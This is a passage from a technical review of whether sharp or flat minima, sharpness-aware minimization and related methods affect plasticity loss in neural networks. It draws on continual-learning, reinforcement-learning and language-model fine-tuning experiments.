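At a step size of 0.01, the sharp network corrects its error in one step, while the flat one removes 2% per step and still has about 12% left after 100 steps. At 0.03, the sharp network's error doubles with each step and training diverges, while the flat network improves steadily. Neither network is inherently more plastic, since the flat one also removes nearly all of its error in one step at a step size of 0.5. Adam narrows the gap because its first step moves every weight by roughly the step size, whatever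 the gradient. At 0.01, that step changes the output by about 0.1 in the sharp network and 0.02 in the flat one, a ratio of about 5 instead of 50.

Experiments on larger networks show the same effect. When *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* rescaled a network's layers partway through training, sharpness spiked immediately. The steeper gradients then moved the network away from its solution, and it computed a different function for a while before returning to nearly its original one.

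Researchers have tried to make sharpness a better predictor of generalisation by removing its dependence on the scale of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the one-unit network, the curvature along *a* is b², so multiplying by a² gives 1 for both pairs of weights, and the same holds for *b*. This makes sense for generalisation, because both pairs compute the same function. But at a fixed step size, one pair adapts in one step and the other needs hundreds. The measure is the same for both, so it doesn't capture the difference that matters for plasticity.

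The effective rank does not separate the two pairs either, since each has one curved direction. In deeper networks, rescaling can turn directions that were too flat for gradient descent to use into ones along which it learns quickly, without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can raise the non-zero eigenvalues above any chosen value, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer.

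Sharpness from an imbalance between layers can persist from one task to the next. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) studies quantities that gradient descent conserves in the limit of very small steps. In the one-unit network, a² − b² is conserved, and it equals 99.99 for the pair (10, 0.1). The sharpness at a minimum, a² + b², can never be smaller than this, so it will be at least 99.99 at every later minimum, whatever the new target. Larger steps do not conserve a² − b². With a step size of 0.03, the sharp network's error grows to about 30 in nine steps, which moves the weights to a much flatter region, where training recovers and settles at a sharpness below 7. The divergence is temporary in this example, but in a large network it could erase everything learned so far, which may outweigh the benefit of a flatter region.

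Josz also points out that there is no agreed definition of flatness, and that the largest eigenvalue can fail to show how the function changes a little further from a minimum. The function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ has a minimum wherever x₂ = 0, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 at all of them. But moving x₂ by 1 raises the function by 1 when x₁ is 0 and by 101 when x₁ is 10.

### Normalised networks become flatter and slower together

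Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall size of the weights that feed into them. For those weights, L(cθ) = L(θ) for any positive number *c*. Differentiating once shows that the gradient at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ, and differentiating again shows that the Hessian at cθ is 1/c² times the Hessian at θ. Doubling the weights therefore divides the sharpness by four without changing any output.

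Larger weights also slow learning. Only the direction of the weights matters, and turning a long vector through a given angle takes a larger movement than turning a short one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define the effective learning rate as η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient steps, so doubling the weights divides it by four as well. For optimisers that normalise the gradient, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖, so doubling the weights halves it.

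Suppose the loss is 5φ², where φ is the angle between the weights and their best direction. If the weights have length 1, the sharpness is 10, and a step size of 0.01 removes 10% of the angle per step. If they have length 2, the sharpness is 2.5, and each step removes only 2.5%. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the original angle remains at length 1 and 28% at length 2. The flatter network can train stably with a step size four times as large, but with the original step size it learns more slowly.

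Normalised weights also tend to grow during training. Changing their length does not affect the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to them, and by Pythagoras' theorem each step makes them slightly longer. Weights that start at length 1 and take steps of length 0.1 reach length 2 after 300 steps. *SingularClip* (2026) counts the resulting decay of the effective learning rate as one of three mechanisms of plasticity loss. The remedies it lists include weight decay, regenerative regularisation and periodically rescaling the weights to a fixed size.

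Lyle and colleagues tested the effect in 2024 by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which they re-randomised 500 times. As the weights grew, the gradients of the network's outputs became unstably large without layer normalisation and shrank with it. In both cases, the network learned later tasks less well. When they rescaled the normalised network's weights to their original size after every task, which does not change its outputs, it kept learning as well as a newly initialised network.

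This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the intervention changed the scale of the weights without changing the function. It is also evidence against the simplest version of the smoothness view, because shrinking the weights restored plasticity even though, by the formula above, it made the landscape sharper.

The Normalize-and-Project method applies this idea by adding normalisation before every non-linear unit and regularly rescaling the weights. Over 200 random relabellings, adding it to several existing remedies for plasticity loss improved nearly all of them and greatly reduced the differences between them. In a sequence of ten Atari games, played through twice, agents using the method learned about as well on the second visit as newly initialised agents. The standard agent did poorly on every game.

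But keeping the effective learning rate constant is not always best. On single Atari games, fixing the size of the weights often made agents worse, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule closed the gap. Growth in the weights had been usefully lowering the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues note that the benefits usually credited to layer normalisation, such as a better-conditioned loss landscape, should not depend on the effective learning rate. Since the agents needed that rate to fall, either those benefits did not matter for optimisation or they depended on the decrease.

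Language models show a similar pattern. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with a method that fixes the size of the weights during pretraining. When the schedule held the learning rate constant for a long stretch, fixing the weights' size kept the effective learning rate at its peak, and the loss fell slowly. With weight decay, the weights grew, which lowered the effective rate, and the loss fell faster. When the schedule steadily lowered the learning rate, the fixed-size weights had a higher loss at first but a lower loss at the end. The loss depended on how the effective learning rate changed throughout training, so measuring that rate, or the sharpness that changes with it, at a single point predicts little about later progress.

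*Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) measured several proposed indicators in the same runs and found that one measure of weight size, the spectral norm, did not track plasticity consistently. The spectral norm is the most that any layer can stretch its input.

### Sharpness and the learned function

Even a measure that ignores scale may reflect the task more than the health of the network. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness depends on how complex the learned function is. They start with ordinary mathematical functions, such as Himmelblau's function, which has four minima. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ranges from about 81 to 134 across these minima, but the function equals zero at all of them, so the flattest is no better an answer than the others.

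They then trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together left less room for the boundary between the classes and made the trained networks sharper, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. Random labels also produced sharper networks, with a much larger increase on one of the two measures. Rescaling layers does not change either measure, so the differences are not artefacts of weight size.

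This matters for shuffled-label benchmarks, where every task requires the network to learn a complicated function. High sharpness at the end of such a task could result from memorising the labels alone. To tell whether earlier training has damaged the network, one needs to compare its sharpness with that of a fresh network that has fitted the same labels.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained larger image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using ten matched starting points for each setting. Networks trained with these methods often ended in sharper minima than plain networks trained without them, and often generalised better. The pattern varied between settings, and among the plain networks, flatter minima went with smaller gaps between training and test performance. Because SAM does not necessarily make a network flatter on every measure, an experiment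 that uses SAM to test the effect of flatness has to measure how flat the resulting minima are.

Other recent work is similarly mixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites theory and experiments in which sharp minima generalise well, including some where flatter minima generalise worse, and suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, also calls the link between flatness and generalisation subtle, but finds that training usually favours flat regions. Keskar and colleagues had attributed this to small-batch noise, and the review adds that the noise works well because it is strongest along steep directions. Some kinds of label noise can reverse this bias. These findings concern performance on data like the training data, and a weak link there is little evidence of how fast a network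 will fit something new.

### From the old landscape to the new

How much we can learn about the new landscape from the old one depends on how much the task changes. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, trained small networks alternately on two sets of labels for the same 128 inputs and varied how many labels differed. Skriloff also varied the size of the solution sets, measured by how often random weights solve each task. This measure is related to flatness but is global, since it concerns the volume of all the solutions rather than the curvature around one.

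Over 9,720 runs, the size of the solution sets explained at most 0.03% of the variation in the outcomes. The fraction of labels that differed between the tasks explained 94% of the variation in how close a network came to performing both tasks at once. It also explained 50% of the variation in forgetting, while the learning rate explained 22% and the time between switches 13%. Skriloff uses "plasticity" for the ability to do both tasks together, which mixes learning with memory, so the study does not test whether a flat minimum speeds up learning. It does suggest that the size of the old solution set poorly predicts what happens after a switch.

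Liu and Mou studied the opposite extreme, tasks that change in many small steps. They proved that gradient descent can follow a minimum as the landscape shifts, under four conditions:

- Around the minimum, the curvature has an upper limit β and a lower limit μ, which must be above zero.
- Each small change turns the old loss f(w) into f(Ww), where W is a matrix close to the identity, so the landscape deforms slightly but keeps its shape.
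- The step size is at most 1/β, and small enough that the weights stay in the valley.
- Training between changes continues until the weights are close to the current minimum.

The theorem requires curvature that is neither too large nor too small, so it draws on both the smoothness view and the curvature-direction view. When its conditions hold, the new valley is the old one moved slightly, so the old valley is a very good guide to the new one.

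Real networks rarely meet the first condition. The one-unit network fails it because one eigenvalue is zero at every minimum, and any network with interchangeable solutions has such flat directions. The guarantee also weakens as changes accumulate. If each change can distort the landscape by 1%, then over 50 changes the proof's upper limit on curvature can grow by a factor of up to 2.7, and the lower limit can shrink by the same factor. A higher upper limit requires smaller steps, which slow learning.

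The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Liu and Mou trained a four-layer network on 5,120 MNIST images with random labels. When the labels switched abruptly between tasks, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. They then split each switch into 50 stages, blending the old labels into equal probabilities for all ten classes and then into the new labels. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect, declining slightly after task 35. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was also lower when the transitions were finer.

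Apart from making the change gradual, passing through equal probabilities could help by removing the network's confidence in the old labels and so restoring curvature. In one of their comparisons, with a single intermediate stage where all classes were equally likely, the decline was milder than with an abrupt switch but still substantial. Losing confidence may therefore account for part of the benefit, but the finer steps clearly added to it.

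## Whether lowering sharpness improves learning in controlled tests

A direct way to test the smoothness view is to lower sharpness on purpose and check whether the network then learns better from new data. SAM suits this test because its objective targets sharpness. Two studies have used it this way on changing data. One, mainly in reinforcement learning, found that SAM helps, while the other, on MNIST, found that it has no effect or does harm.

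### Growing data and reshuffled labels

*PLASTIC* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) divides plasticity into input plasticity, the ability to adapt when the inputs change, and label plasticity, the ability to adapt when the correct output for a given input changes. A game-playing agent needs both, because it reaches new screens as it improves and revises its estimates of how good each action is.

They tested input plasticity and label plasticity on CIFAR-10 with a small network of three convolutional and three fully connected layers. For input plasticity, they split the 50,000 training images into 100 chunks of 500 and added one chunk to the training pool every 500 updates. For label plasticity, they kept the images and reassigned the labels 100 times. Each reassignment moved whole classes, so every cat might change from class 3 to class 4. They ran each test with 30 random seeds.

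Lee and colleagues compared two methods that smooth the loss landscape, SAM and layer normalisation, with two that keep gradients flowing through the network, CReLU units and periodic resets of the last few layers. SAM and layer normalisation helped considerably on the growing data but only marginally on the reshuffled labels. CReLU and resets produced large gains on the reshuffled labels and modest ones on the growing data. A network with all four methods improved most.

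These scores are accuracies on images outside the training set, so the growing-data test may measure generalisation more than trainability. Each stage draws 64,000 images (500 updates of 128 images) at random from the pool, which is 128 draws per image when the pool holds 500 images and 1.28 when it holds all 50,000. Over the whole run, the network trains on each image in the first chunk about 664 times and each image in the last chunk about once. It can overfit the early images long before the late ones are added, much as in a warm start, which usually harms generalisation rather than trainability. SAM also raises test accuracy when the data never change, so the same effect may account for some of its gain here.

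Training accuracy would separate a network's ability to fit new data from its ability to generalise. Rosseau and colleagues report it for random labels but use held-out data for tasks with meaningful labels. The distinction matters particularly for layer normalisation. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined agents that learn only from their current behaviour, and found that layer normalisation removed the loss of plasticity in training performance but had inconsistent effects on generalisation. When the data shift was a permutation, networks with layer normalisation did much worse on test data than a plain warm-started network. Adding a mild form of shrink-and-perturb or regenerative regularisation fixed both the training and generalisation problems.

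In the label test, all images in a class get the same new label, so the network can keep its features and change only the 1,280 last-layer weights that determine its ten outputs. Klein and colleagues cite an argument that adapting to changed labels requires, in theory, updating only the output layer. Resets discard the weights that the reassignment made wrong, which may be why they did so well. Random labels are a harder test because each image gets its own new label, so SAM's weak effect on reassigned classes may not carry over to them.

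Even so, the result raises doubts about the smoothness view. Lyle and colleagues based that view in 2023 on probes that gave networks new labels for familiar inputs, but smoothing barely helped Lee and colleagues' network when labels changed.

### Scores on Atari games and simulated bodies

Lee and colleagues then added the same methods to reinforcement learning agents and tested them on two benchmarks. Atari-100k allows an agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. The other benchmark consists of 11 medium-difficulty tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent learns to control a simulated body using camera images in two million steps. They ran each method ten times per task.

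An Atari score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a human player. The table gives the interquartile mean, with the uncertainty interval in brackets. This mean averages only the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games cannot dominate it.

| Method | Atari-100k | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 0.258 (0.224–0.292) | 213 (146–304) |
| Layer normalisation | 0.259 (0.235–0.293) | 412 (332–488) |
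| SAM | 0.325 (0.296–0.354) | 278 (196–371) |
| CReLU | 0.256 (0.224–0.287) | 338 (133–566) |
| Resets | 0.343 (0.314–0.373) | 514 (434–590) |
| All four | 0.421 (0.388–0.457) | 565 (498–626) |

SAM raised the Atari score by about a quarter, but the gain was uneven. Average scores rose in 16 games and fell in 10. In Battle Zone the score rose from 4,088 to 13,999, while in Kung-Fu Master it fell from 20,412 to 16,380. The plain mean over all games, which gives more weight to large successes, rose only from 0.476 to 0.501 with SAM, compared with 0.660 for resets. On the control tasks, SAM's interval overlaps heavily with the base agent's.

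The two smoothing methods also helped on different benchmarks. Layer normalisation nearly doubled the control score but did not help on Atari, whereas SAM clearly helped only on Atari. If both worked by lowering sharpness, they should have helped on the same benchmarks.

### Sharpness and score in the same agents

Lee and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue in the Atari agents and the fraction of active units in the last layers. SAM and layer normalisation both smoothed the loss landscape, and SAM by itself was enough to produce the smoothest one. CReLU and resets kept more units active.

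Layer normalisation lowered sharpness without improving the Atari score. Agents with resets scored slightly higher than agents trained with SAM, despite having much higher curvature. Klein and colleagues conclude from this comparison that sharpness cannot be the only mechanism behind plasticity loss.

On Atari, agents trained with resets scored slightly higher than those trained with SAM. Their intervals overlap, and resets had the higher average in only 15 of the 26 games. But the agents trained with resets were much sharper, so they should have scored well below the SAM agents if sharpness alone determined how well an agent kept learning. Resets had a far larger lead on the control tasks, 514 to 278, but the curvature measurements come from Atari.

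Reward is also an indirect measure of plasticity because it depends on what the agent tries as well as how fast it learns. Klein and colleagues describe evidence that resets improve exploration. A reset changes which actions the network overrates and underrates, so the agent tries different ones. Resets could therefore beat SAM partly for reasons unrelated to plasticity.

A technique that Klein and colleagues describe, plasticity injection, comes closer to isolating the ability to learn. It freezes the last part of the network, h, and adds two identical copies of a freshly initialised part. One copy, h₁, can learn, and the other, h₂, stays frozen:

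Q(s) = h(s) + h₁(s) − h₂(s)

Here Q(s) is the agent's estimate of future reward in state s. The two new terms cancel at first, so the injection gives the agent fresh weights to train without immediately changing its estimates. If the agent's score then climbs substantially, lost plasticity had been holding it back. Injecting agents trained with and without SAM would show how much of SAM's Atari gain came from preserved plasticity.

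Lee and colleagues have a different explanation for why resets did better. They argue that smooth minima protect only against changes in the inputs, so other methods must deal with changes in the targets. This fits the CIFAR-10 results but fits the Atari results less well, because an Atari agent constantly sees new screens, yet layer normalisation, which helped with new inputs on CIFAR-10, did not help on Atari.

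In more recent work, the benefit of layer normalisation also varies with the problem. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared layer normalisation with resets in agents that receive noisy observations. Using either method or both improved final performance on the two harder tasks, but not on an easier one, making a simulated two-legged body run. The advantage of resets grew with the noise, and resets alone beat resets with layer normalisation at all three noise levels. Lee and colleagues found the reverse on Atari-100k, where adding layer normalisation to agents with resets raised their score from 0.343 to 0.396.

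### What SAM adds to other methods

Lee and colleagues also tested the methods in pairs on Atari-100k. Each row of the table shows one agent's score after SAM or resets are added.

| Starting agent | No addition | With SAM | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 0.258 | 0.325 | 0.343 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.259 | 0.341 | 0.396 |
| CReLU | 0.256 | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| SAM | 0.325 | – | 0.411 |
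| Resets | 0.343 | 0.411 | – |

Adding SAM improved the agent in all four comparisons, by 0.067 to 0.116, which is the best evidence that it helps Atari agents. Layer normalisation added only 0.016 to agents with SAM but 0.053 to agents with resets, so the benefits of the two smoothing methods seem to overlap more than those of a smoothing method and a reset.

SAM computes extra gradients, so Lee and colleagues also built a version of their agent that needs less compute. It drops SAM and CReLU, keeps layer normalisation and resets, and applies shrink-and-perturb to the convolutional layers at each reset. They compared the two versions at three replay ratios. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step of play, and raising it tends to make plasticity loss worse.

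| Replay ratio | Cheaper version, without SAM | GPU hours | Full version, with SAM | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.5 | 0.421 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.468 | 1.0 | 0.545 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.536 | 1.9 | 0.571 | 3.8 |

At the same replay ratio, the full version scored 0.005 to 0.077 higher, but it had no consistent advantage with equal GPU time. With one GPU hour, the lighter version scored 0.468 and the full one 0.421, and with 1.9 hours they scored 0.536 and 0.545. The full version's lead also didn't widen steadily as the replay ratio rose, though one might expect it to if SAM mainly countered the plasticity loss that a high ratio makes worse. This comparison doesn't isolate SAM, since the two versions differ in two other ways, and the scores average only five runs.

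Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on a pretrained network. They took SimTPR, a 30-layer convolutional network pretrained on recorded Atari play, and trained a new head on top of it for 100,000 steps. They used only SAM and resets, because layer normalisation and CReLU would have changed the pretrained architecture. Each reset fully re-initialised the head and partly re-initialised the pretrained layers.

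| Replay ratio | Neither method | Resets | Resets and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.709 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.780 | 0.834 |

Resets account for most of the improvement. Adding SAM to resets raised the score by 0.067 at the lower replay ratio and 0.054 at the higher one, but the intervals with and without SAM overlap at both ratios. Without either method, doubling the replay ratio cut the score by a third. The scores don't include SAM alone, so they can't show whether it would have prevented that drop.

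Restricting SAM's uphill step to the convolutional layers of the Atari agent worked almost as well as applying it to the whole network, while restricting it to the head lowered the score in agents without resets. Klein and colleagues report that plasticity loss concentrates in the later layers, which is why most reset methods target them. If SAM worked by restoring plasticity, it should help most in those layers. Its success in the early layers fits better with an improvement in the image features the agent learns.

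On the control tasks, applying SAM to the critic mattered more than applying it to the actor, the network that chooses actions. In these agents, only the critic's loss updates the shared convolutional layers, so applying SAM to the actor alone does not change how those layers are updated.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also found that SAM's effect depended on which network it trained, in an agent that learned from a fixed set of partly corrupted recordings. SAM raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0 when it trained only the network that estimates the value of each state. It lowered the score when it trained the network that rates individual actions, the actor, or both. Because the recordings never change, this is not a test of plasticity, but it shows that SAM can help a reinforcement learning agent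 for another reason, robustness to bad data.

### SAM against plain gradient descent on MNIST

Koster and Kukla avoided the complications of reinforcement learning by testing SAM on two sequences of MNIST tasks. The first had 100 tasks, each with its own random rearrangement of the pixels. The second had 45 tasks, one for each pair of digits, such as telling a 3 from a 7. They trained a small fully connected ReLU network with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with SAM and with a gradient-norm penalty. This penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss:

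L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖

They used two learning rates, 0.01 and 0.001, and ran each setting ten times. After each task, they measured test accuracy on that task, then reported the average change from one task to the next. The table gives these changes in ten-thousandths.

| Optimiser | Permuted pixels, rate 0.01 | Permuted pixels, rate 0.001 | Digit pairs, rate 0.01 | Digit pairs, rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
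| SGD | −3.2 | +3.6 | −4.2 | −2.7 |
| SAM | −42 | −4.6 | −61 | −4.8 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | −6.2 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −3.2 |

SAM did worse than SGD in all four comparisons, by a wide margin at the higher learning rate. The gradient-norm penalty did better than SGD on the digit pairs at a learning rate of 0.01, but worse in the other three comparisons. Koster and Kukla concluded that penalising sharpness does not significantly improve plasticity and may make the loss of plasticity worse.

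Several features of the test weaken this conclusion. The paper did not measure sharpness, so SAM may have failed to find flatter minima or may have found them without any benefit. The paper's formula for SAM uses ρ for the radius and λ for a separate penalty on the size of the weights, but it reports only λ = 0.1 and no radius. If the experiment used that weight penalty only with SAM, the penalty could explain some of the decline.

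The gap between the two sharpness methods points the same way. To first order, moving a distance ρ uphill along the gradient raises the loss by ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM minimises approximately

L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖

This is the gradient-norm penalty with ρ in place of λ. The two methods should behave alike when ρ is small and their strengths are similar. Yet at the higher learning rate, SAM's accuracy fell about seven times as fast as the penalty's on the permuted pixels and about fifty times as fast on the digit pairs. Something other than the preference for flat regions probably caused much of that decline.

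Another problem was that the baseline network's accuracy hardly changed with SGD, so there was little loss of plasticity for a remedy to prevent. At the lower learning rate on permuted pixels, accuracy rose slightly. Even with 800 permuted tasks, Prakash and colleagues needed a fairly large step size to make the loss of plasticity easy to see.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They average the change in accuracy from one task to the next, so the values in between cancel and only the first and last matter. If accuracy is 0.95 on the first of 100 tasks and 0.92 on the last, the average change is about −0.0003. The digit pairs differ in difficulty, so the result may depend on which pairs came first and last. Koster and Kukla also do not give the units. If accuracy is a fraction, SAM lost about 42 percentage points over the permuted tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their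 remark that all the methods had similar accuracy. If it is a percentage, SAM lost less than half a point.

The test therefore gives little support for using SAM to preserve plasticity, but it is too weak to rule out a benefit where plasticity loss is severe. Koster and Kukla suggest that permuted MNIST may be a poor example of continual learning, or that some unknown factor may cause both high sharpness and plasticity loss.

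### What else SAM changes

An experiment with SAM isolates the effect of sharpness only if SAM changes nothing else that matters. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) showed in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* that SAM also changes the network's features. They measured feature rank as the number of principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to explain 99% of the variance in a layer's outputs. In ResNet-18 networks trained on three image datasets, a larger radius ρ always gave a lower rank, but test error fell and then rose as ρ grew.

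SAM also lowered the rank in other architectures. In one large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank halfway through the network was 387 with standard training and 250 with SAM. The only exception among the published ImageNet models compared was an MLP-Mixer, where SAM raised the rank three quarters of the way through the network from 301 to 477.

A small ReLU network shows how this can happen. Let *f* be its output for one example, *r* the error and ½r² the loss. The gradient of the loss is *r* times the gradient of *f*, so SAM's approximate objective becomes

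½r² + ρ|r| ‖∇f‖

SAM can lower the second term by reducing the error or by making the output less sensitive to the weights, which means shrinking ‖∇f‖. Part of that sensitivity comes from the hidden units' activations, so SAM pushes them down. If *z* is the total input to an active unit and *x* is the example, each step of size η lowers *z* by about

ηρ|r| ‖x‖² z / ‖∇f‖

in addition to the change that fits the data. With η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1, an error of 2, an example of length 1 and ‖∇f‖ = 2, this push removes 0.1% of the unit's input per step. At an error of 0.02 it removes a hundredth as much. In training on fixed data, the push is therefore strongest early on. In continual learning, the error jumps whenever the task changes, so one would expect the push to return at each switch.

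By the same expansion, SAM also multiplies the part of the step that fits the data by 1 + ρ‖∇f‖/|r|. In the example, this factor is 1.1 at an error of 2 but 11 at an error of 0.02. SAM therefore takes steps that are too long near a minimum, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had to switch it off halfway through training to let their small network converge fully. The longer steps might also help explain why SAM did so much worse at the higher learning rate on MNIST.

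Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) left fewer units active in both a small network and a ResNet-18. In a network with 100 hidden units, trained to imitate a network with three, SAM reduced the feature rank from 19 to 4. At the largest perturbation radius, only 10 of the 100 units responded to any training example. The weights grew as the radius increased, whereas weight decay shrinks them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 77% of the units in the last block stayed active with SAM at a large radius, compared with 100% under standard training.

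Researchers often associate dead units, larger weights and lower feature rank with lost plasticity. SAM tends to lower feature rank, whereas the L2-ER regulariser rewards high-rank activations to prevent spectral collapse.

A lower rank need not make features less useful for new data, though. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the low-rank features still worked well for classifying images from a different dataset. In a vision transformer, SAM did not reduce the number of active units, and the rank reduction came mainly from the attention layers. In Lee and colleagues' Atari agents, SAM on the convolutional layers increased the number of active units in the head, while SAM on the head reduced the number in the convolutional layers. SAM can therefore increase or reduce the number of active units, depending on the architecture and on which layers it is applied to.

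*Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) notes that methods designed to lower sharpness can improve generalisation in other ways, so SAM's benefits may come from something other than flatness. It proposes recording statistics of SAM's uphill steps in one training run and replaying them in a separate run of ordinary gradient descent. Varying the timing of these steps, or the layers they affect, can show which features of SAM matter. On a plasticity benchmark, the same design could help separate the effect of flat minima from that of disturbing the weights.

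### Several independent causes

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al.) argues that several mechanisms cause plasticity loss independently, so fixing one can leave the others in place. These mechanisms include weight growth, regression targets with a large mean, and a process that begins when a task change suddenly shifts the inputs to hidden units.

They observed this shift by training a network on random MNIST labels until it converged, then reshuffling the labels and continuing from the same weights. At first the network mainly unlearned its old predictions, which were confident but now wrong. During this phase the gradients were large, and the updates tended to raise or lower a unit's input for every training image at once. Later the gradients for different images pointed in more varied directions, and some of the damaged units recovered.

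Suppose a ReLU unit receives inputs of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 for three images, so it outputs 0, 0.2 and 0.9. If an update lowers all three inputs by 1, the unit outputs zero for every image and passes back no gradient. If the update raises them by 1, the unit outputs 0.5, 1.2 and 1.9, the same as its inputs. It still passes back a gradient, but it acts linearly on these images, so it no longer helps the network represent nonlinear functions. Lyle and co-authors call units in this linear state "zombie units".

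Counting active units would miss this second kind of damage, because a linear unit is always active. *Load Balancing Neurons* tracks how often each unit fires. On a long sequence of two-class ImageNet tasks, ordinary training pushed most units' firing rates towards zero as accuracy fell. Resetting dormant units largely prevented this, but many units then fired on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. SAM pushes activations down, which might keep units from becoming linear but increase the number of dead ones, so its net effect could differ between tasks.

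How abruptly the labels change also matters. Lyle and co-authors trained a convolutional network on random CIFAR-10 labels and re-randomised between 1% and 100% of them at a time, keeping the total number of changes equal. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, but changing even 10% at a time caused a rapid decline.

Networks that lose plasticity for different reasons can end up with similar damage. Lyle and co-authors compared the neural tangent kernels of three networks that had lost plasticity: one trained on targets with a large mean, one with many dead ReLU units and one with leaky ReLU units. In all three, the parts of the kernel that link different images had become nearly low-rank. This helps explain why curvature often changes when plasticity falls, even if curvature did not start the decline.

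They therefore looked for a good remedy for each mechanism and combined them. They call this a "Swiss cheese model", because a problem that gets past one remedy may be stopped by another. Layer normalisation keeps the units' inputs in a useful range, and weight decay limits the growth of the weights. With both, several architectures kept improving over 20 successive CIFAR-10 tasks. The combination also helped on wildlife photographs from 20 camera locations, where the network trained on one location at a time. In reinforcement learning, however, weight decay interfered with learning, so they used layer normalisation and a categorical loss there, with modest gains.

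Their penalty on large gradients, which did not consistently beat this combination, closely resembles SAM's approximate objective. They tested it in networks that already had layer normalisation but no weight decay, so the test shows only what the penalty adds to layer normalisation.

If the causes are independent, the effect of SAM should depend on which one dominates in each benchmark. SAM may not help a network whose units have died but may help one whose update steps are too large for its steepest directions. The Atari results fit this, since layer normalisation had no effect alone but raised the score of agents that also used resets.

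Few recent studies have run controlled tests of whether SAM improves learning. *SingularClip* compares its method with six others, including resets, spectral regularisation and shrink-and-perturb, on five standard plasticity benchmarks, but it does not test SAM. Networks trained with resets lost very little plasticity on these benchmarks, which agrees with the strong results of resets in reinforcement learning. The main recent test of how SAM affects later learning, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, concerns language models.

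## Whether language models trained to flatter minima are easier to fine-tune

Developers usually build a language model in stages that resemble a very short continual-learning sequence. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues from those weights on a much smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where extra pretraining made the final model worse, although one would expect a better pretrained model to give a better fine-tuned one. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

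### When more pretraining gives a worse model

Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, because its developers had published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, and tuned the learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by about 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed at the level of one pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

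A model with seven billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show the effect.

To find the cause of overtraining, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also damaged these models more. They call this progressive sensitivity. Overtraining begins when additional pretraining increases the damage from fine-tuning by more than it improves the model.

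A two-layer linear network of width *d* shows how this can happen. In pretraining it learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but noise of size γ in the weights then adds 2dγ²σ. With d = 50 and γ = 0.1, the added loss equals σ. Learning a feature of strength 3 therefore removes 9 and adds 3, which lowers the noisy network's loss, while learning one of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds 0.5, which raises it. The features learned late are weak, so long pretraining eventually increases the noisy network's loss.

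The fine-tuning version of this theory has a consequence for plasticity. Fine-tuning can move a feature that the network has already learned to whatever strength the new task needs, but a feature still at zero stays there. Suppose the pretraining data call for a strength of 1 and the new task for 3:

| At the end of pretraining | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|
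| Feature not yet learned | 1 | 9 |
| Feature learned | 4 | 0 |

In this example, longer pretraining raises the loss on the old data from 1 to 4 and lowers the loss on the new data from 9 to 0, so overtraining makes the network more plastic and less stable.

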